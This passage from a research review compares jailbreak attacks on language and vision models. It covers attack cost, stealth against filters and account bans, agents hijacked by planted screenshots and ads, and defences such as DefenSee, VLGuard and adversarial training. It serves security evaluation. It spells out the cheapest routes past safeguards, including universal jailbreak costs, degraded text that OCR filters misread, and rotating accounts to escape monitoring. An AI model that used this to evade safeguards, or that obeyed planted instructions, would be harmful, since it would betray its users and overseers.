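Comparing these attackers requires a common measure, such as the number of calls each makes to the target. *Fair ASR* re-tested 11 attacks on text models, allowing each the same number of calls, and found that the best attack depends on that number. With five calls each on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP, which uses a language model to refine its prompts, had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. With 100 calls, Best-of-N had the higher rate, at 96.0% compared with 91.5% for TAP.

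Complex attacks did not generally beat simple ones. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, averaged a 90.7% attack success rate (ASR) across five models, higher than six of the seven attacks that used a language model. Best-of-N averaged 81.3% with up to 100 calls. AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses strategies based on the target's replies, reached about 90% on the Llama models but only 16% on gpt-oss-120b. The researchers suggest that this model's refusals were too uniform for the attack to learn much from them.

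Counting calls to the target omits the work an attacker does elsewhere. ReNeLLM, the most successful attack in the comparison, needed an average of only 3.9 calls to the target because it rewrote its prompts many times with its own language model. This rewriting used the attacker's computation, and the target's operator could not see it. *Fair ASR* therefore reports calls to the attacker's model separately.

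### Counting computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single unit for all the work in an attack, the number of arithmetic operations. It estimates that one pass of L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2 × N × L operations. It adds up the passes through the target, the attacker's model and the judge, and any gradient computations. Its main measure is the number of operations an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests.

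Two attacks with the same attack success rate can differ considerably in the computation they need. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, three attacks each succeeded on 99% of requests within ten steps. To reach a 50% success rate, an attack using randomly chosen templates needed 8.2 trillion operations, one that rewrites its prompt after each reply needed 15.5 trillion, and a gradient attack needed 20 trillion. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the same attacks needed 22.8, 38.9 and 399.7 trillion operations, respectively, to reach 50%.

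The larger model made the gradient attack 20 times as expensive, but the templates less than three times as expensive. An attacker who wants the cheapest method would use templates anyway, so a developer who measured only the gradient attack would overestimate the protection the larger model gives. Part of the increase comes from the extra computation a larger model needs for every reply.

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer this unit because it does not depend on the attacker's hardware and puts gradient steps and queries on the same scale. They also found that, within a single model, some categories of harm took up to five times as much computation to attack as others, a difference that an overall average would hide. They tested only open text models with at most 8 billion parameters, using attacks of at most ten steps. For a hosted model, the unit also doesn't measure what the attacker spends,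 because the company does the computation for each reply and the attacker pays only the listed price.

### Counting dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the cost of searching for a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in one dangerous field. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced attacker. The four targets in the table were their makers' flagship models at the time.

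| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Expected cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102–$206 in four fields, over $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307–$581 in four fields, over $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in all five fields |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in all five fields |

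The four other fields are chemistry, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. "Over $14,200" means that random search found no universal jailbreak. If one exists, the team is 95% confident that finding it this way would cost at least that much.

The estimate is roughly a product of three quantities:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

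The formula also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. The costs in the table are for the "smart" attacker, who first tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The remaining candidates each get another 95 attempts, which completes the full test of 103. If one candidate in ten passes the screening, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. The "blind" attacker, who doesn't screen candidates, would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Screening therefore cuts the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11.

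The sums are for an attacker who already has the team's software, its list of techniques and its automatic judges. They exclude attacks that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the target, which are, according to the leaderboard, more effective against the best-defended models but much more expensive. Most of the techniques use text, though some turn the text into a picture. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence of resistance to combinations of known text techniques, but provide little evidence about resistance to the image attacks of Cui and colleagues or to MM-Plan.

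### The cost of copying

All three units measure the effort of finding a jailbreak. Someone who copies it pays only to send it. If finding a universal jailbreak for chemistry on Grok 4.5 costs $102 and 100 people use it, the search costs about a dollar per user.

*IDEATOR* measured how well copied attacks work by sending the images and texts generated against MiniGPT-4, unchanged, to three other models. The ASR was 82% on LLaVA, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Chameleon, compared with between 7% and 16% for the requests without an attack. An attacker who reuses these images and texts needs no attacking model or image generator. All three targets were open models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates would probably be lower on a current commercial service.

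An image that succeeds in a Best-of-N attack can be reused only for the request it contains, and even then it works only about a quarter of the time. A universal jailbreak is much more useful to copy, but the developer can block it once it circulates. For this reason, the FAR.AI team expects exact copies of public prompts to work less well, so it adapted the ideas behind them instead. None of these studies measured how long a shared jailbreak keeps working, which a developer would need to know to estimate the risk from copying.

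### Whether skill still matters

Skill helps attackers find jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one field, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. But the expert mostly did better on pairs of model and field where random search also succeeded, and found nothing on the two models that had resisted random search. For Grok and Gemini, skill saved time and money but did not reveal a different kind of weakness. An unskilled attacker with the same software could have found a universal jailbreak for a few hundred dollars.

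Breaking the best-defended models probably still takes skill. Researchers achieved the 13.8% success rate on GPT-5 by designing and training a special attacker, and simple methods hardly worked on that model. Once such an attacker exists, however, its users need only a computer that can run it. Zhang and colleagues withheld the parameters of their trained planner for this reason, while Cui and colleagues published their code.

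Expertise affects how soon a new attack appears and who finds it first, but it has much less effect on who can use the attack afterwards. An attacker with no expertise may still have access to a trained AI attacker or a universal jailbreak. A threat model should therefore not assign an attack to a "skilled" tier just because it was hard to invent. It is better to separate tiers by the number of attempts, the level of automation and the attacker's chances to practise on other models, because a tester can set each of these in an experiment.

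## When stealth matters and from whom the attack must be hidden

Many tests of perturbation attacks limit how much each pixel may change, so that a person would not notice the alteration. This limit only makes sense if someone sees the picture and would object to an obvious change. There is usually no such person when a jailbreaker uploads a picture to their own chat account. The picture may still have to get past an automatic filter, and repeated attempts may have to escape the operator's account monitoring.

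### A person who sees the picture

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would have to use a change nobody can detect. A less visible change often helps the attacker, for instance because the attack can be used for longer before anyone notices it. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can usually try a visible one.

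They also point out that the person who sees the picture may be on the attacker's side. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but the viewers will put up with odd cropping or a wide border if they can follow the fight. A jailbreaker has even more freedom, so a limit on pixel changes excludes attacks they could use, such as typographic attacks and images of obvious noise.

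The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change under the usual limits. Where a human observer does matter, showing people the pictures is a better test.

Some attackers need to fool a human viewer. *Laundering AI Authority* argues that invisible changes to images matter more now that people trust VLMs on social platforms, in search engines and in shopping agents. It covers cases such as a user asking a platform's assistant about a picture in a post. If the picture looks ordinary, the user has little reason to doubt a false answer. This is not a jailbreak, because the user is the victim.

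### Images planted for an agent

A third party who plants an image for an agent to read rarely controls everything the agent sees. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that attackers in the physical world cannot adjust every pixel a camera records, but they can put a sticker on an object. They give up on making the change imperceptible so that they can alter that patch however they like. A banner advertisement gives an attacker similar control over part of a computer agent's screenshot.

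NVIDIA showed PaliGemma 2, a small open VLM, a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. An attacker with full access who could alter the whole picture changed the answer from "stop" to "go" within 20 optimisation steps. Patches optimised in the same way depended so heavily on exact placement, lighting and camera noise that they would be unlikely to work as real stickers without further optimisation under varied conditions. An advertisement on a screen avoids the problems of lighting and camera noise, though its position may still vary.

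How well the attacker must hide the patch depends on who else sees it. NVIDIA notes that imperceptibility may be irrelevant if a fully autonomous system processes the image. If the user watches the agent work, a square of coloured noise might prompt them to stop the agent. A specification for an agent should therefore state who sees the planted content before the agent acts on it, and whether they can intervene.

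Visible patches can affect what agents do, but many attacks fail before they affect the agent's environment. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed attacks on open computer-use agents from the screenshot to the final effect. Across 600 cases, the success rate was 84.5% on the first of their three measures, but only 20.3% when they required a real effect on the environment.

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a planted message works better if it looks realistic. The researchers placed attacker-written text in the comments, reviews and messages shown in screenshots of ten mobile apps. Five VLMs took the action the attacker wanted in 23% to 30% of 1,111 cases. Human raters scored these screenshots 3.02 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 2.52 for an earlier attack, AgentHazard. But AgentHazard succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often on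 the three apps that both attacks covered.

Guo and colleagues found no correlation among their own screenshots between attack success and realism as scored by a language model (ρ = −0.03). Looking realistic apparently does not help persuade the agent, so realism is worth the attacker's effort only if a person might be watching. The evidence is limited because the human raters often disagreed, the two attacks used different screenshots, and nobody measured how often the agents made the same mistakes without an attack.

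An attacker can also hide the outcome. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, counted a planted instruction as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and finished the user's task. A user who checks only whether the task is done might then not notice the attack. With up to ten attempts per case, their adaptive attack succeeded on 24% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 4% and 0% for fixed, hand-written instructions. An attacker who cannot make ten attempts on one victim could practise on their own copy of the agent.

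### Whether success makes an attack detectable

An automatic filter would have a lasting advantage if attacks had to become more conspicuous to work. *The Great Contradiction Showdown* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that VLM jailbreaks face this trade-off between success and stealth. Its argument uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory about how often a guess must be wrong when the evidence is incomplete.

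Let X be the harmful response the attacker wants, chosen from a finite set 𝒳. The attacker sends text Y₁ and an image Y₂, and the model produces a response X̂. The probability that the attack fails is then

Pr(X̂ ≠ X) ≥ [H(X) − I(X; Y₁, Y₂) − 1] / log₂|𝒳|

H(X) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which response the attacker wants. The mutual information I(X; Y₁, Y₂) is how much the text and image reduce that uncertainty. For example, with 1,730 equally likely responses, H(X) is about 10.76 bits. An input that reveals 5 of those bits must fail at least 44% of the time. Once the input reveals about 9.76 bits, the lower limit on the failure rate is zero.

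The result assumes that the set of responses is finite and that the text and image are the model's only source of information about the desired response. It also counts every response other than X as a failure, whereas a real attacker would probably accept many responses.

Under these assumptions the inequality is correct, but it concerns how much an input reveals about the request, not how unusual the input looks. A clearly printed page can reveal a request completely and still look like any other page. Kao and colleagues try to close this gap by claiming that mutual information is lowest when two parts of the image have equal entropy and two parts of the text do too. For an image, entropy measures how varied the pixel brightness is.

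The proof gives only an upper bound on mutual information, and that bound can fall without the mutual information itself falling. If an attacker wrote half of a request in each half of a picture, the two halves could have equal entropy while the picture revealed the whole request. The theory therefore does not show that attacks must become easier to detect as they become more successful.

The inequality suggests that if the model can work out the request from the input, a filter that reads the input equally well could in principle do so too, but one that reads it less well may miss the request.

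Kao and colleagues also built a detector that divides each picture along lines at several angles and finds the largest difference in entropy between the two sides. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary picture. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on Hades, the combined attack described earlier, and between 0.79 and 0.96 on pictures from MM-SafetyBench.

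The detector scored only 0.45 to 0.62 on SAW, an attack that blends words into a generated illustration to make them stealthy. The researchers designed SAW with the detector in mind but did not optimise it directly against the detector's score. Even this limited adaptation reduced the detector to roughly chance. The detector also wrongly flagged 88.2% of harmless pictures with random black and white specks, but an extra filtering step cut this to 0.4%.

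The experiments give only weak evidence that stealth makes an attack less successful. On Gemini, Hades succeeded on 25% of requests and SAW on 17%, but on GPT-4o both succeeded on about 1%. On LLaVA-1.5, SAW succeeded on 39%, compared with 37% for the typographic attack FigStep and 34% for requests with no attack.

### Text that is hard to read

Blurred or shrunken text might get past a filter that reads words in pictures, but the attack works only if the model can still read the text and complies. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether making the text harder to read helps the attacker.

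Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, drew 1,000 harmful prompts as black text on a white background, in 12 font sizes. They also applied ten changes, such as blur and rotation, to a medium-sized version. To measure how closely each picture matched its source text, they used embedding models, which turn pictures and text into comparable vectors. For a picture I of a prompt p, the distance is

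d(p, I) = ‖ v(I)/‖v(I)‖ − v(p)/‖v(p)‖ ‖

where v is the vector from the embedding model. A distance of zero means the two vectors point in the same direction. Across font sizes, greater distance went with a lower ASR on all four target models, with correlations from −0.71 to −0.93.

Each correlation uses only 12 averages, one per font size, not individual pictures. Success levelled off at moderate sizes while the distance mostly kept falling, so much of the correlation comes from letters too small for the models to read reliably. Heavy blur similarly reduced the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 18% to 0.7%.

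Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, rendered 770 harmful requests as images at nine resolutions, from illegible to sharp. The ASR was near zero for illegible text, highest for degraded but readable text, and lower again for sharp text. On one version of Qwen3-VL, for example, it was 67% for degraded text and 35% for sharp text.

| | Balakrishnan and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
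|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000, with several kinds of jailbreak wording | 770, all in one role-play template |
| ASR on Claude Sonnet 4.5, typed text | 47% | 0% |
| ASR on Claude Sonnet 4.5, most successful image setting | 22% | 43% |
| Barely legible text | Near zero on GPT-4o and Claude | Near zero |

The two studies disagree on whether typed text or images work better against Claude, partly because they used different prompts. In one, Claude refused every typed request in the role-play template, so images could not do worse. The other used several kinds of jailbreak wording that already worked on Claude almost half the time as text, so images could do worse. That study was also run with the service's guardrails switched off.

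Both inverted-U and falling curves are possible if success depends on reading and compliance:

ASR = Pr(model reads the request) × Pr(model complies, given that it has read it)

Suppose a model reads sharp text every time and complies with 5% of requests, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 5%. If the model reads degraded text only 90% of the time but complies with 50% of the requests it reads, the ASR rises to 45%. If the text is so faint that the model reads it only 5% of the time, the ASR falls to 2.5%, even if compliance stays at 50%.

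A follow-up from Cisco, where Balakrishnan and colleagues work, separates the two factors. The team took 50 prompts whose degraded images had failed on GPT-4o and Claude, and altered each image's pixels to bring it closer to its source text in embedding space. With very small text, GPT-4o's reading failures fell from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one attack succeeded. With heavily blurred text, Claude's rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 28%. GPT-4o generally refused once it could read the request, while Claude often complied.

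The studies therefore agree that illegible text fails, but their results differ for text that is degraded but readable. The letter heights they tested overlap, yet Balakrishnan and colleagues found no clear peak in the shared range. The studies used different prompts, image layouts and judges, and nobody has yet run both sets of prompts through the same procedure.

Song and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading degraded text leaves a model with less capacity to check for harm. They ruled out a lower number of visual tokens as the cause by padding the degraded pictures with blank space to match the token count of a sharp picture. The ASR stayed high. They also found that signs of harmful content appeared in later layers than for sharp text. This fits their explanation but does not prove it. The role-play template also matters. Without it, the ASR on the same Qwen3-VL model was only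 12% for degraded text and 3% for sharp text.

Degraded text can also be harder for a filter to read than for the model. PaddleOCR, a standard program for reading text in images, read 68% of the characters in the degraded pictures correctly, whereas eight of the ten VLMs read more than 90% correctly. One remedy is to have the VLM copy out the text, judge the copy, and only then answer. This cut the ASR on Qwen3-VL from 67% to 4% and caused no false refusals on 300 ordinary document tasks, but it roughly doubled the length of the output. The attacks in this test were not designed to defeat the extra steps.

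### False alarms

A filter that detects most attacks can still be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million images a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary images raises 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

πt / [πt + (1 − π)f] = 90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

where π is the share of images that are attacks, t is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take about 21 people working eight hours a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%.

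AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raises about 12 false alerts for every real one if 2% of agent runs are attacks, and about 250 if 0.1% are. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the share of a prompt-injection detector's alarms that were correct fell from 89% to 7% as the share of ordinary inputs rose from 90% to 99.9%.

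The filter that Guo and colleagues tried against planted messages would raise far more false alarms. They asked a VLM whether each screenshot looked authentic, and it flagged 58.7% of the attacks but also 36.5% of the clean screenshots. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 3.65 million of 10 million clean images.

An attack can therefore escape a filter without looking exactly like ordinary traffic, as long as it scores below the lowest threshold the operator can set without causing too many false positives. For this reason, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting the detection rate for each family of attack at a strict false-positive rate, and measuring false positives on realistic traffic.

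An operator can make a noisy filter more useful by running a second check whenever it raises an alarm. If the second check clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 81 real ones remain, so 45% of the remaining alarms are real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both struggle with the same kind of picture. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may make up a larger share of cases. For an agent, that could mean checking before a payment instead of at every screenshot.

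### Account monitoring and new accounts

Account monitoring can make use of a weaker signal than a filter that judges single images, because an attacker who keeps trying gives it many chances. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, the operator flags each attempt with probability d = 0.05, and a flag closes the account. A flag on a successful attempt comes too late, because the attacker already has the answer. Let P be the chance of ever succeeding. The attacker either succeeds now or, if the attempt fails without a flag, is back where they started:

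P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

P = p / (p + d − pd) = 0.02 / 0.069 ≈ 29%

Without monitoring, an attacker with the same chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed eventually. Monitoring that misses 95% of attempts still stops about seven in ten attackers who have one account each.

New accounts weaken this protection quickly. If the operator cannot link an attacker's accounts, the chance of success with n accounts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance with one account. It rises to 50% with two accounts, 82% with five and 97% with ten. If the operator improves detection and flags half of all attempts, the chance falls to 4% with one account but still reaches 33% with ten.

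If the monitor had the same 0.1% false-positive rate as the filter above, closing accounts after a single flag would also wrongly close up to 10,000 accounts a day. Waiting for a second flag would raise the attacker's chance with one account from 29% to 50%, the same as giving the attacker a second account.

Researchers have studied this problem in image classifiers for years. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) measures a defence by how many accounts an attacker must create, assuming each requires something the attacker must obtain, such as a valid credit card or phone number. In the example above, an attacker needs 3.4 accounts on average, which would cost about $17 at $5 each. *Blacklight* (2020) warns that attackers with enough resources can continue an attack through fake accounts, which are hard to eliminate.

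Comparing each input with earlier ones can reveal an attacker who sends many similar pictures. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), detectors that stored the last 50 queries usually caught a gradient attacker at the next query, unless the first altered image had already worked. Such detectors would probably also catch the VLM attacks that estimate gradients from many nearly identical pictures. But *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that innocent users also send similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera.

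Large operators close many accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, for all kinds of violation. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million in the previous six months. These figures don't show how many of the accounts belonged to jailbreakers, or how many people came back.

Some organisations can obtain thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. The campaigns aimed to copy the model's abilities, not to jailbreak it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." An individual jailbreaker would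 struggle to obtain that many accounts, but ten would be enough in the example above.

An attacker who has practised on another model may need only one account. If practice raises the chance of success per attempt to 80%, the formula gives an overall chance of 99%. Someone who plants an image for an agent may not need an account with the agent's operator, so the operator can examine only the innocent user's history.

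## Whether a defence tested on one class of attack withstands another

An image filter and an account monitor examine different evidence, so each can miss an attack that the other would catch. The same is true of defences closer to the model. Designers usually test a defence on the kind of attack they built it for, so the results don't show how well it would work against other kinds.

### Where defences act

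*OmniSafeBench-MM* collects 15 defences for VLMs. Thirteen work outside the model, by checking or changing the input or examining the answer. The other two retrain the model or change how it generates its answer. A slightly finer division makes it easier to see what each kind can miss.

| Kind of defence | What it does | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Examines the picture and text before the model answers | CIDER | Attacks without the feature it looks for |
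| Protective prompt | Adds a warning or instructions to the input | AdaShield | Harm that the model fails to recognise even after a warning |
| Internal signal | Monitors or adjusts the model's calculations | JBShield | Inputs optimised to keep the signal normal |
| Safety training | Changes the model's parameters | VLGuard | Attacks unlike the training examples |
| Output filter | Examines the finished answer | Llama Guard 3 | Harmful answers that look innocent by themselves |

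CIDER is an input check that depends on one feature of an attack, the noise added to the picture. It removes noise from the uploaded picture and measures how much this changes the picture's similarity to the typed request. The change tends to reveal an optimised perturbation. A clean picture that shows the request as text contains no such noise, so CIDER has little to detect.

In principle, an output filter's protection doesn't depend on the class of attack, because a harmful answer is harmful however the attacker obtained it. The filter still has to recognise the harm, and filters differ widely in how well they do that.

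### DefenSee's three steps and its test set

DefenSee combines an input check with a protective prompt. It first prepares three views of the picture: a heat map of the regions that most and least activate an image model, a cut-out of the foreground, and any words in the picture. GPT-4o then describes the heat map's regions and the foreground in text. Finally, DefenSee puts these descriptions, the words and the user's message into a template that instructs the target model to look for harm step by step and explains how to refuse. This is meant to move the decision into text, where models refuse more reliably.

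DefenSee's ASR on MiniGPT-4 was low and varied little between types of image. Wang and colleagues measured 1.70% for pictures of text, 1.58% for generated scenes and 0.92% for pictures that combine the two. AdaShield-A, the best of the competing defences, had an ASR between 7% and 9%.

Wang and colleagues intend the heat map to expose hidden alterations to the image, which would make it relevant to perturbation attacks. But MM-SafetyBench contains no such attacks, so the low rates are evidence only about drawn text and generated scenes.

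The test set is also too easy to show what each view contributes. Of the 1,680 combined pictures, 30 got past the full defence, as measured by counting refusal phrases. Removing the component that reads words raised the number to 32, and removing either of the other two raised it to 38. GPT-4o may have read the words in the other views anyway, or most of the refusals may be due to the protective template.

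DefenSee does not run on every input. To avoid refusing harmless requests, it first compares the input with small collections of malicious and harmless examples and calculates two scores:

s_mal = highest similarity to a malicious example

s_ben = 1 − highest similarity to a harmless example

The thresholds are 0.72 for the first score and 0.16 for the second. In the paper's main text, DefenSee runs if either score exceeds its threshold, but in the appendix it runs only if both do. Under the appendix's rule, a jailbreak that resembles none of the malicious examples skips the defence, and an attack of a new class is the most likely to do so.

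Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds using samples from MM-SafetyBench and MM-Vet, a collection of 218 harmless questions about pictures. They then tested the defence on the same two collections, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new data. Even so, DefenSee refused between 12% and 14% of the harmless questions, compared with between 13% and 28% for AdaShield-A.

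### Cross-tests on older models

Weng and colleagues compared four defences in 2024, on open models that are now old. They tested CIDER only on perturbation attacks and left those attacks out of their tests of AdaShield, so the results can't show whether either defence works against attacks outside its own class.

The other two, VLGuard and JailGuard, were tested on both classes. VLGuard retrains a model on safe and unsafe combinations of pictures and text. On the four models where Weng and colleagues could apply it, the average ASR fell to between 3% and 9% for drawn text and generated pictures, and to between 1% and 4% for perturbation attacks. VLGuard's protection appears to transfer very well between the classes, although FigStep still succeeded 33% of the time on one model, Qwen-VL, down from 42%.

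A baseline from the same study weakens this conclusion. Across all six models, typed harmful requests with a blank picture had an average ASR of 40%. The perturbation attacks, which also include a typed request, averaged between 37% and 42%. Most of the optimised pictures therefore added nothing, probably because the researchers had built them on other models. To defeat these attacks, VLGuard mainly had to teach the models to refuse typed harmful requests. The low ASRs after VLGuard training are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who optimises a picture on the retrained model itself.

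JailGuard makes several altered copies of an input and compares the model's answers to them, on the theory that alterations disrupt a jailbreak more easily than an ordinary request. It made every attack somewhat less successful, but the average ASR stayed between 12% and 27%. It also greatly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. One version of MiniGPT-4 fell from 0.227 to 0.044 on MM-Vet, where a perfect score is 1. CIDER cut LLaVA-1.5's score from 0.306 to 0.191, AdaShield-A halved it, and VLGuard left it almost unchanged.

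### Thirteen attacks and fifteen defences

*OmniSafeBench-MM* defines a successful attack more strictly than most studies do. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and for level of detail. An attack succeeds only if all three ratings are at least 3, so a vague or evasive answer doesn't count.

The researchers tested 13 of the defences on GPT-4o against four attacks, none of which needs access to the model. FigStep is the typographic attack described earlier. CS-DJ distracts the model with an unusual arrangement of pictures, HIMRD splits a harmful request between picture and text, and MML disguises the request in a form the model has to decode. The table shows the ASR for six of the defences.

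| Defence | Kind | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| AdaShield-S | Protective prompt | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| JailGuard | Input check | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% |
| CIDER | Input check | 3.2% | 9.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% |
| QGuard | Input check | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| MLLM-Protector | Output filter | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
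| ShieldLM | Output filter | 21.1% | 9.1% | 56.3% | 7.2% |

The class of an attack is only a rough guide to which defences will work against it. AdaShield-S, which uses a fixed warning, removed 87% of FigStep's successes but only a third of MML's, a weakness that testing on FigStep alone would not have revealed. JailGuard and CIDER were nearly useless against three of the attacks but among the best defences against CS-DJ, which neither was designed to stop.

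Of the two output filters, MLLM-Protector blocked nearly every harmful answer on MML and ShieldLM blocked almost none, so a defence's position doesn't determine its performance. But the comparison doesn't include refusals of harmless requests, so some of the lowest rates may come from defences that block too much.

If each defence in such a table is given a single coverage score, the ranking can depend on how that score is calculated. QGuard is slightly ahead of MLLM-Protector on a plain average (5.6% to 5.9%), but MLLM-Protector is ahead on the worst result (14.9% to 18.7%). The average reflects attackers who use the four methods equally often, whereas someone who knows which method works best will use that one. Both scores also depend on which attacks the testers included. Adding a second variant of FigStep, for example, would give typographic attacks more weight in the average without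 making the test broader.

The published comparisons cover 60 of the 195 possible pairings of the 13 attacks with the 15 defences, and none of the 60 includes a perturbation attack. Five attacks that use gradients were tested only without a defence, and their success rates on MiniGPT-4 ranged from 15% to 63%.

### Training on optimised attacks

Adversarial training tries to prepare a model for the worst input an attacker could send. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, apply it to pictures and text together. Their method, E2AT, appears as ProEAT in an earlier version of the paper. Adversarial training solves two nested problems:

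minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, x is an input, y is the desired answer, and L measures how far the model's answer is from y. The inner step searches the set S of permitted alterations for the δ that makes L largest. The outer step then adjusts θ to reduce L under that alteration.

E2AT alters each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 and optimises a string of text. It trains the connector and the language model on the results, along with ordinary conversations that help preserve the model's usefulness. The researchers tested it mainly on other kinds of attack, including text templates, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench's pictures. The table gives the ASR on LLaVA-1.5.

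| Defence | Trained on | Text templates | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69% | 36% | 32% |
| Robust CLIP | Altered pixels | 64% | 34% | 25% |
| VLGuard | Safe and unsafe pictures and text | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| E2AT | Altered pixels and optimised text | 8% | 18% | 0% |

Robust CLIP, which retrains only the image encoder, hardly helped against text drawn in images on this model. This is unsurprising, since an encoder that ignores small pixel changes must still represent words accurately. But on another model, mPLUG-Owl2, it cut FigStep's success rate from 32% to 4%. VLGuard stopped both image attacks but left half of the text templates working, so an attacker could upload any picture and put the jailbreak in the typed message.

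E2AT had the most even results of the three, which is some evidence that training on optimised attacks helps against other kinds. The exact figures are less certain, because elsewhere in the paper what appears to be the same LLaVA model has an ASR of 7% instead of 18% on FigStep, and 27% instead of 0% on the MM-SafetyBench pictures.

Lu and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. The success rates of three optimisation attacks fell from 68%, 98% and 100% on the original model to 2%, 8% and 8% after training. This is a better test than most VLM defences get. A plot of success rate against the number of optimisation steps would make it more convincing, because a model can look robust if the search stops too early.

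### Why near-perfect scores are easy to get

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, ask why VLMs seem so easy both to attack and to defend. Two defences that take little effort to apply each cut FigStep's ASR to zero. Retraining with VLGuard's data lowered it from 90% on LLaVA-1.5, and AdaShield-A, which only adds a prompt, lowered it from 85% on another model.

Both defences carried over to unseen collections of attacks, and one partial explanation is that the defended models refuse too much. Guo and colleagues gave these models safe pictures with a request for a caption, and harmless questions without a relevant picture. Both defences led models to refuse many of these ordinary inputs.

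Lu and colleagues had the same problem when they trained LLaVA to respond to attacks with one fixed refusal. FigStep's success rate fell to zero, but the model also began to refuse legitimate requests. Its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 50.5%, compared with 57.7% when they trained it on more varied responses.

The way researchers count successful attacks can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Guo and colleagues built a sham defence that instructs the model to answer as usual and then add an apology. On FigStep, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero for all three models they tried, because the judge checked responses against a list of refusal phrases. On MM-Vet, one model appeared to refuse every question while answering almost as accurately as before.

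Some phrase lists would lead to the same mistake even without a sham. The list used for DefenSee includes "avoid" and "It's important to note", which can both easily appear in a harmful answer that comes with a warning. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the phrase list's results with GPT-4o's judgements.

To see whether different judges at least agree, Guo and colleagues compared a phrase list with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

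κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

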